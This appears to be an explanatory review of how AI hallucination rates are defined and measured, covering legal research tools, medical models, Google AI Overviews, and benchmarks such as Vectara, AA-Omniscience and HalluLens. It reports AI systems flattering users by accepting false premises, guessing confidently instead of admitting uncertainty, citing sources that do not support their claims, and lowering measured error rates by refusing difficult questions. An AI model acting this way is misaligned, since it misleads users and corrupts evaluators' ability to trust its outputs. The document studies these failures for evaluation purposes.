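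"The original language of *A Secret* was Japanese" is a narrow claim about one film, so it isn't an overgeneralization in the way that output D, "Drug X relieves asthma", is. But the model made this false claim partly because it extended a pattern too far, which can also be called overgeneralization. Someone who saw only the output would probably call it a fabrication. Overgeneralization in this second sense is therefore one possible cause of hallucination, and treating the two as rival categories confuses a cause with a kind of output.

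Bowen Xu's definition counts false generalization as hallucination, so it can easily accommodate this. A definition that excludes every failure of generalization would have to exclude the error "Japanese", along with many others that look like ordinary invented facts. It would also need to account for Cheng and colleagues' finding that the same process sometimes leads to the right answer by luck.

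### How far the experiments separate the causes

None of these experiments directly compares fabrications with bad inferences. That would require both kinds of error from the same model, on questions of similar difficulty and form, and a treatment that removes one kind but not the other. Instead, semantic entropy separates unstable answers from stable ones, the re-elicitation test separates errors that rewording can fix from errors that it can't, and the classifiers mostly separate one skill from another. In each case, an invented fact or a bad inference could belong to either group.

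The interventions on graph puzzles and irrelevant sentences identify causes of errors, which repeated sampling cannot do. But these causes don't fit neatly into the usual categories. In the graph puzzles, the model invents information and reasons validly from it to a wrong conclusion. With irrelevant sentences, the model misapplies a pattern and produces what looks like an invention. Errors have different causes, but there is little evidence that they fall into two groups, hallucination and faulty reasoning.

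A definition of hallucination by cause is more likely to work if it classifies single steps instead of whole answers. In the puzzle about shirts, the invented friendship would be the hallucination, and the conclusion drawn from it would be sound. Output F, "Symptoms fell by 18%, so about 14 of the 80 were cured", has a correct premise but a faulty inference. Classifying steps requires written reasoning that a reader can inspect and trust. Several of the models in Heyman and Zylberberg's study had hidden reasoning, and the edits by Lu and colleagues suggest that fixing a visible step often doesn't fix the answer.

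Most of the evidence also comes from small or old models, partly because researchers need access to a model's internal states. Orgad and colleagues used no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues, writing two years later, used none larger than 12 billion in their main tests. Cheng and colleagues found the effect of irrelevant sentences about as often in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as in one with 8 billion. But they used base models, and the later training that turns a base model into an assistant might change how often an irrelevant sentence affects the answer.

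## Tests of deployed tools in law, medicine and web search

People who test a commercial AI product usually can't examine the model inside it, and may not know which model it is. They see the question, the answer and sometimes a list of sources. Many of these products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so an error can come from a bad search, a misread document, a faulty inference or all three. Testers therefore tend to judge answers by their content and look for causes afterwards, if at all.

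### Legal research tools

Courts have reprimanded lawyers for submitting briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, sell AI tools that search a legal database before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

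Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims with 202 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025, first released in 2024). They registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on a particular court or date, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. In one of these, they asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

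The researchers graded each answer by hand. The table shows how they would label five answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
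| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support the claim. Their test of grounding is stricter than the usual one in computer science, which requires only that a claim agree with the retrieved documents. If the search returns a ruling from the wrong state and the model reports it accurately, they still call the claim misgrounded, because a lawyer can't rely on that ruling. By their definition, output E in the asthma example (the 25% figure from an outdated report) is a hallucination even if the model copied it accurately.

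They ran the questions between March and May 2024 on three tools, with these results:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it seldom gave a full answer, since it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated about 46% of the time, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

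Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement makes the whole response count as a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with no change in its errors per word, its hallucination rate would have been roughly 26%. Length therefore explains only about half the gap between the two tools.

The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth evaluator, who hadn't seen the original labels, regraded 48 of the responses and agreed with 85% of the labels (kappa 0.77).

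### What went wrong in the legal answers

Some of the errors resemble the disputed outputs in the asthma example. Westlaw's tool made a reversal like output C when it cited *Robers v. U.S.* for the rule that a lender who receives a borrower's collateral has recovered part of the loan. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. Ask Practical Law AI overgeneralized, like output D. It wrote that courts could in theory admit a dying person's statement as evidence in any case, but the federal rule allows this only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

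Several faults can also combine in one answer. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. They think the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. The tool credited the opinion to Wilgarten, although its own description of the case suggested a Judge Ellis wrote it, and the real author was a Judge Brinkema.

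The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and suggest likely causes:

- **Poor retrieval:** The search misses the most relevant sources. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.
- **Inapplicable authority:** The answer relies on law that doesn't govern the question. Asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court.
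- **Reasoning error:** The model has useful documents but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' rights to what they made in the game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the game's owner.
- **Sycophancy:** The model goes along with a user's mistaken premise.

The next table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated responses that each cause contributed to. A response can have more than one cause.

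| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

On these figures, defining hallucinations by their cause could substantially change the comparison. If reasoning errors don't count as hallucinations and we drop every response in which one played a part, Westlaw's rate falls from 33% to about 13% and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to about 12%, so the two tools look almost equal. If we instead drop every response in which poor retrieval played a part, Westlaw's rate is about 26% and Lexis+ AI's about 9%, so Westlaw looks nearly three times as bad.

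I wouldn't put much weight on either pair of numbers, because the causes are hard to separate.

 

One question, for example, was whether the judge in a lawsuit over a plane crash should grant the airline's motion to dismiss. Ask Practical Law AI fetched documents on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence. The search failed probably because the tool hadn't worked out what the question was about, which is a kind of reasoning failure. Magesh and colleagues also call the *Second Life* mistake both a reasoning error and "a simple factual error" in describing a passage.

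The tools also don't show which passages of a document the model received. In the tax court example, the model may have ignored the information that the case was irrelevant, or may never have received it.

Some errors may come from product design. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the false statement stays in the answer without the citation that would have warned the lawyer.

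### Would the rate be lower if only invented cases counted?

Much of the dispute over the study concerned its definition of hallucination. Jeffrey Pfeifer of LexisNexis told LawNext, a legal technology news site, that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". LawNext agreed that the definition was broader than some people's, because it includes answers that cite real sources when those sources are irrelevant or contradict the answer.

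LawNext also printed Dahn's "nearly zero" remark in full. Dahn described how ordinary chatbots make up cases, statutes and citations, then said that with retrieval, Thomson Reuters didn't often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". This statement could be true even of a tool that hallucinates in 33% of its responses by Magesh and colleagues' definition.

The published article doesn't count invented cases separately, so it doesn't show how often the tools invented them. None of its 20 examples of hallucinated responses cites a nonexistent case, though one cites a paragraph that isn't in the federal bankruptcy rules. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different problems, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. The article's short list of "fabrications" can't be used either, because it includes misreadings of real cases.

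Invented cases were probably rare, but there may have been some. A footnote mentions a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

Magesh and colleagues released half of their data, covering 101 questions, and held back the rest for future tests, so someone could check every citation in the released half. Even if a tool had invented no cases in its answers to those questions, it could invent them in up to about 3% of its answers to similar questions.

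They defend the broad definition by imagining a tool that cites *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in response to every question. If only invented cases counted as hallucinations, its citations would be "hallucination-free". The example is a good reason not to buy a tool just because it carries that label. But it doesn't show that "hallucination" is the right word for an irrelevant citation, since a critic could call the tool useless instead.

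Their more practical argument is that misgrounded claims can be more dangerous than invented cases. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented a Missouri law on camping as valid and cited the ruling that struck it down. A lawyer would have to read that ruling to discover the error, whereas looking up an invented case is enough to discover that it doesn't exist.

### Were the questions and tools the right ones?

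The first version of the study tested only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, because the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law wasn't meant for this kind of research. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker supported the objection by asking the Westlaw tool why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. It correctly replied that she hadn't, whereas Ask Practical Law AI had answered as if she had.

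The company then gave the researchers access. Westlaw's tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which supports the company's complaint, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Replying to the updated study for Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that internal tests had found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found a higher error rate partly because it included types of question customers rarely or never ask.

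This may explain some of the difference, but the tools were most accurate on the strangest questions, those with false premises, and their hallucination rates were also high on general legal research, including bar exam practice questions. Dahn's post also doesn't define "accurate", so a correct answer with a bad citation might have counted as accurate.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. They wrote difficult questions to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, and only the companies know what lawyers usually ask. A fair estimate of that rate would need a random sample of real questions, graded by people outside the companies.

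The products have also changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study tested versions older than Westlaw's CoCounsel and Lexis's Protégé. It also discusses *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), in which a lawyer's brief, prepared with CoCounsel, cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The federal appeals court distinguished these errors from "hallucinations" featuring fictitious cases, but still held the lawyer responsible. Magesh and colleagues would presumably count the false quotations as hallucinations. The brief shows that such errors can get past a law firm and reach a court, but not how often CoCounsel makes them.

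### Medical models and tools

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model produces. (This is not the Kim group that audited conference papers.) The paper's introduction gives a second definition, quoted in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, that also requires potential harm. Neither definition mentions the cause of the misleading content. A trivial error, such as the wrong year for a drug's approval, might meet the first definition but not the second.

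They gave 20 case reports from Massachusetts General Hospital to five general-purpose models and had seven clinically trained annotators, most of them doctors, check the output. The table gives the hallucination rates for four of the models.

| Model | Putting events in order | Explaining laboratory results | Suggesting diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.25% | 2.25% | 1.0% |
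| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |

Kim, Jeong and colleagues conclude that models are better at inferring a diagnosis than at extracting facts and dates from a report. The results for three of the models in the table fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o did worse on diagnoses than on laboratory results. They also note a discrepancy in their data for Gemini 2.0 Flash's diagnoses.

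*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites this study for the figure that more than 64% of hallucinations were linked to reasoning and not to missing knowledge. That seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two are compatible if putting events in order counts as reasoning. If the 64% comes from tasks like these, though, the tasks make that result more likely. The case report supplies the dates and test results, so a model that gets them wrong can't be lacking that knowledge.

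The annotators also disagreed about what was wrong. GPT-4o's timeline for one patient left out a gastric bypass operation six years earlier, and one annotator marked this as a hallucination. Another objected that the timeline put some findings at the wrong visit, and a third said its content was accurate but didn't account for the timing of the patient's visits. Leaving out the operation could mislead a doctor, so it fits the study's definition, but it isn't an unsupported claim. Under Van Deemter's logical definition, it would be an omission.

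The researchers measured agreement as the proportion of labels used by either of two annotators that both used. It averaged 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the level of risk, where 1 would mean identical labels. They call this moderate agreement, which overstates it. If doctors agree this little about the type of an error, their judgments about whether bad reasoning caused it are unlikely to be much more reliable.

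The study also used Med-HALT, a benchmark that divides its questions into tests of "reasoning hallucination" and "memory hallucination". One reasoning test uses multiple-choice questions whose right answer is "none of the above", and one memory test gives a paper's database number and asks for the title. A model could easily fail the reasoning test because it doesn't know the medicine, so the labels describe the tasks better than they describe the causes of error.

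*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, cites the study by Kim, Jeong and colleagues as finding that general-purpose models avoided hallucination 76.6% of the time and medical models only 51.3%. The survey suggests that narrow training can weaken a model's factual knowledge. However, the medical models in the study were small ones built on Llama, such as MedAlpaca-13B, while the general-purpose models included o1-preview and Gemini 2.0. The gap may be due more to the strength of the underlying models than to medical training.

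#### Counting fabrication and bad reasoning separately

Some medical researchers distinguish hallucinations from reasoning errors. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* defines hallucination as fabricated information, such as a symptom that isn't in the patient's records. Doctors separately sorted the causes of wrong diagnoses into five types, including missing knowledge, misread clues and inadequate diagnostic reasoning. Because a wrong diagnosis didn't automatically count as a hallucination, the researchers could examine whether models that invent symptoms also get more diagnoses wrong, without the two being linked by definition.

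*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* treats hallucination as an umbrella term covering seven types. One type is faulty medical reasoning, and another includes misrepresented citations.

A broad hallucination total is less of a problem when researchers also publish the count for each type of error. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a tool that checks prescriptions for problems. Without added reference material, the tool hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions, or 19.7%. Nineteen of these errors were wrong advice about doses, 16 were invented drug interactions and seven were false statements about what a drug is for. A reader who counts only the invented interactions as hallucinations can therefore calculate a rate of 7.5%. The legal study's published totals don't allow this kind of recalculation.

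Adding drug information to the tool's input cut the number of prescriptions with errors to 10, or 4.7%. Eight of the remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Errors about doses and uses therefore fell from 26 to at most two, while interaction errors fell by only about half. This fits the earlier point that retrieval helps less when a model has to infer the answer, though 10 errors are too few to be sure.

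### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear with its search results. In May 2024, after some of them had drawn ridicule, Google published an explanation, *AI Overviews*. Google said the answers "generally don't 'hallucinate'" or make things up as other AI products might, because they rely on top web results. It attributed most errors to misreading queries or the language on web pages, and to a shortage of good information.

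MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that Google calls such shortages of information "data voids". Android Central reported that the system had taken nonsensical and satirical queries too seriously and filled the gap with an internet troll's answer. Google planned to detect nonsensical questions and limit its use of content written by users.

An overview that repeats a troll's answer is much like output E, because the search returned a bad source and the model copied it correctly. Rathkopf's definition excludes errors inherited from the input, so under it Google would be right not to call this a hallucination. Myakala's definition includes misleading content that comes from incorrect retrieval, so the overview would count as one.

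Google's other two explanations fit output E less well. If an overview presents a satirical page's joke as fact, it repeats the source's words but changes their meaning. The system introduced that error, so even a cause definition might include it. If the system misinterprets the query, it may give a true answer to a different question. Magesh and colleagues would put an irrelevant answer in the same class as a refusal, but a user who doesn't notice the mismatch may still form a false belief.

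#### Correct answers with poor sources

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* summarizes a later test that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times* on 4,326 Google searches. Google's AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time with the model Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't support rose from 37% to 56%.

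Whether the overviews improved therefore depends on the definition of hallucination. If only false answers count, the rate fell from 15% to 9%. If the definition also includes correct answers that the links don't support, the rate rose from about 46% to 60%. Magesh and colleagues' rule wouldn't necessarily produce the higher figures, because it applies only when an answer presents a source as support, and some links may just be further reading.

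Google told the *Times* that the test had "serious holes". The questions came from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which Google said contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. According to The Decoder, SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so failures are more likely than in ordinary use. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes.

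TechSpot reports that in Google's internal tests, Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without access to Search. The error rate in Oumi's test was 9%. The difference suggests that retrieval prevents many errors, but only if the two sets of questions were about equally hard.

Retrieval was a weak point in an earlier test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. As Fortune (2025) reported, researchers gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were wrong more than 60% of the time, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and failed to retrieve the right article in more than half of cases. They also seldom declined to answer when they should have. Many of these errors therefore had at least two causes, since the search missed the article and the model answered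 when it could have declined.

Even when the search succeeds, it can be hard to tell where the error arose. Search Engine Land describes an example from the Oumi test in which someone asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the organization's own site but said there was no record of his induction. The model may have misread the page or received only part of the site, or the system may have added the link after the model wrote the answer. Readers can't tell from the overview which of these happened, though Google could find out from its own records.

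## How the definition changes the measured rate

All seven outputs in the asthma example are hallucinations under one definition, but only three are under another. The table scores them by five rules, with the trial sentence as the source. We assume that sentence reports the trial correctly. "Open" means the output and the source aren't enough to decide.

| Output | Unsupported by the source | False in the world | Contradicted by the source | Arbitrary across repeated samples | Unsupported or misleading, from retrieval, generation or inference |
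|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented second study | Yes | Yes | No | Open | Yes |
| B: 38% instead of 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
| C: reversed comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
| D: "relieves asthma" | Yes | Open | No | Open | Yes |
| E: 25% from an old report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| F: "so about 14 were cured" | Yes | Open | No | Open | Yes |
| G: disease of the airways | Yes | No | No | No | Open |
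| Rate | 100% | 57–86% | 43% | 0–71% | 86–100% |

None of the seven follows from the trial sentence, so all of them count as unsupported, including G, which is true, and the rate is 100%. If the evaluator also accepts the outdated report as a source, the rate falls to 86%, because E agrees with that report.

If only false claims count as hallucinations, G no longer counts. D and F are undecided, because only further medical evidence could show whether the drug helps asthma patients in general or whether about 14 patients recovered.

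Only B, C and E contradict the source. The trial sentence doesn't rule out a second study, a wider benefit or 14 cures, so A, D and F pass, as does G. This rule gives a definite rate from one document, but it doesn't count the invented study as a hallucination.

The fourth rule is Farquhar and colleagues' test for confabulation, which requires an answer to be both wrong and arbitrary. G fails the test because it is true, and E should fail because it should recur whenever the model is given the same report. Determining whether the other five are arbitrary would require repeated runs.

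The last column follows Myakala's definition. It includes E even if the evaluator accepts the old report as a source, because the search returned the wrong document. Whether G counts is open, because the trial sentence doesn't support it but any medical textbook would, and it misleads nobody.

These percentages don't predict how often a real model hallucinates, because the seven outputs are meant to expose disagreements. They are also based on counting each output separately. If a model had written all seven in one answer and the evaluator scored whole answers, the rate would be 100% under every rule except arbitrariness.

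The unit matters in the same way for ordinary answers. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are wrong, independently of one another. An answer with 10 claims then has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 79% chance.

### What three benchmarks count

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that tests models on summarizing articles. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions without any documents to consult. *HalluLens*, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, tests whether a model's answers agree with its training data. All three report a "hallucination rate", but each rate has a different denominator.

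| | Vectara | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | HalluLens, short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A summary | An answer | An answer |
| Reference | The article | An answer key drawn from academic and industry sources | A Wikipedia passage, standing in for the training data |
| What counts | Summaries that score below 0.5 on Vectara's detector | Wrong answers | Wrong or unverifiable answers |
| Denominator | Articles the model summarized | Questions the model didn't answer correctly | Questions the model attempted |
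| Lowest published rate | 3.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (late 2025) | 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 27%, Llama 3.1 405B (April 2025) |

#### Vectara: support from an article

Vectara's current test uses more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and adds "Do not infer." Output G would therefore break the instructions, as would an inference that follows perfectly from the article. (Whether the detector would mark such an inference as a hallucination is a separate matter.)

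Vectara describes hallucinations as factually incorrect information, but its test measures whether a summary is faithful to the source article. A summary should therefore pass if it repeats an error in the article and fail if it corrects the error.

When the current version launched, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Vectara doesn't explain why these strong reasoning models did worse than the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The reasoning models may add more inferences, which this prompt forbids but some definitions wouldn't count as hallucinations.

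Refusals to summarize an article don't count towards a model's hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. To expose this, Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarized, and its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarized at least 95%.

#### AA-Omniscience: what a model does when it isn't right

The first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from published sources. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it even though they have not become worse.

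Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate as

> wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know, rather than how often a user receives a wrong answer.

Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the description, Fable was wrong on about 12% of the questions. Those 12 are out of the 21 in every 100 that it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate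 could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. The most accurate model in the test has a rate about seven times as high, though few people would choose LFM3-1.7B for factual questions.

#### HalluLens: agreement with the training data

Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation, so that a model can't have memorized the test. Three runs gave similar results, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point.

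In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues don't count a false claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, but this part of the benchmark compares each answer only with a reference answer from Wikipedia. If a model repeats a mistake from another website in its training data, the test counts it as a hallucination despite the definition. The test differs from a factuality test mainly in its choice of questions, which avoids facts the model had no chance to learn.

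Another part of *HalluLens* has questions about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and counts any specific information about them as a hallucination. A third part requires longer answers and checks each claim against Wikipedia. GPT-4o did best on this part, with an average of 71% of its claims supported.

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems. But researchers still use the test. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it to assess agreement with training data, and pairs it with RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated words in answers based on retrieved documents.

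#### A model can lead one ranking and do badly on another

In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the net-score ranking on the first version of AA-Omniscience. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives its score as 13, compared with 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus. But on Vectara's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro missed the top 25. Its hallucination rate there was 13.6%, about four times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

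These results are compatible, since Gemini 3 Pro could recall more facts than its rivals and still add unsupported material to a summary. Someone choosing a model to summarize their contracts has good reason to prefer the Vectara ranking, though neither test used those contracts.

### The same answers with different denominators

The choice of denominator can change a rate even when the questions, answers and grades stay the same. OpenAI's article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. For every 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 incorrectly, and declined 52. The older o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 incorrectly, and declined one.

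GPT-5-thinking-mini's hallucination rate is 26% (26 out of 100) when the denominator is all questions, 33% (26 out of 78) when it is only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and 54% (26 out of 48) when it is only the questions the model attempted. The corresponding rates for o4-mini are 75%, 99% and 76%.

GPT-5-thinking-mini has the lower rate in each case, but changing the definition sometimes changes the ranking too. *HalluLens* gives enough detail to recalculate its results on short questions. The last column uses Artificial Analysis's formula, although *HalluLens* has no separate class for partial answers.

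| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 43% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 12% | 27% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 8% | 48% | 9% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers of the 13 models. Its hallucination rate is the third-lowest by Bang and colleagues' measure but the second-highest by Artificial Analysis's formula. Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest correct answers because it refused 83% of the questions, but it has the lowest hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's formula.

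Under this formula, a model's hallucination rate can even rise when the model answers more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the roughly nine questions in every 100 that it got neither fully right nor wrong. It would then give 88 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%.

The formula is still useful to a developer who is training a model to admit ignorance, because it separates the model's willingness to guess from the amount it knows. For someone who wants to know how often to expect a wrong answer, the share of attempted questions answered incorrectly is more useful. By that measure, Fable's rate is about 13%.

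### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy instead of a hallucination rate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explains how this rewards guessing and how to change it.

Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the claim that the asthma trial found an 18% reduction. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining to answer scores zero. A guess can't score lower than "I don't know", however small its chance of being right.

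The result changes if a wrong answer costs L points. With a probability p of being right, the average score for guessing is

> p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining scores zero, guessing has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is one point, above 75% when it is three points, and above 90% when it is nine points. At 30% confidence, the model should decline under all three penalties.

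The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA in science and SWE-bench in programming. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, may give some. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that another hallucination test would help much, because developers would still choose between models mainly by accuracy.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%, but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* already counted wrong answers separately from questions not attempted, but people often quote only the accuracy.

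A model that always writes "I don't know" would score zero and beat both models, so a penalty can make a useless model look good. The right penalty also depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight an elevator can carry.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. Under open rubrics, GPT-5-thinking-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that it was originally less accurate because it declined to answer, not because it knew less.

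They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and declined to answer when they judged their two answers inconsistent. With ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both wrong answers and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

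With the rule stated in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. That result therefore shows that a second attempt helps, and only the results at higher penalties support abstention.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models remained overconfident even though the prompt told them how the scoring worked.

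Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to any error a model is unsure about, whether it invents a fact or draws a doubtful conclusion. It is less useful for errors a model makes with complete confidence, because a model certain of a false answer will give it whatever the penalty. They also didn't train any models with the new scoring, so the experiment shows which method a developer would prefer, but not how much hallucination would fall.

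### How well automatic detectors agree with people

Large benchmarks rely on software to decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two common methods with human judgment. ROUGE, an older measure, compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer, and researchers often count an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. The other method uses a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the answer is correct.

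ROUGE penalizes correct answers for containing words that aren't in the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Hartford" and a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", five of the six words don't match, so the score is only 0.29 and the correct answer is counted as a hallucination.

Three people labelled 200 answers by a Mistral model to questions that users had typed into Google. They agreed well with one another (kappa of 0.80). The GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with the human labels at 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE.

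| Method | Share of its flagged answers that people also called hallucinations | Share of human-labelled hallucinations that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 96% |
| ROUGE | 40% | 96% |

These scores imply that people labelled 70 of the 200 answers as hallucinations, GPT-4o-mini 91 and ROUGE 167. The hallucination rate for the same answers is therefore 35%, 46% or 84%, depending on who or what labels them.

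The gap would probably be smaller in a random sample, because the researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which the two methods disagreed. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, including in the human labels. Vectara, Artificial Analysis and Bang and colleagues all exclude refusals from the count, so a detector that agreed perfectly with these human labels would still be unsuitable for their benchmarks.

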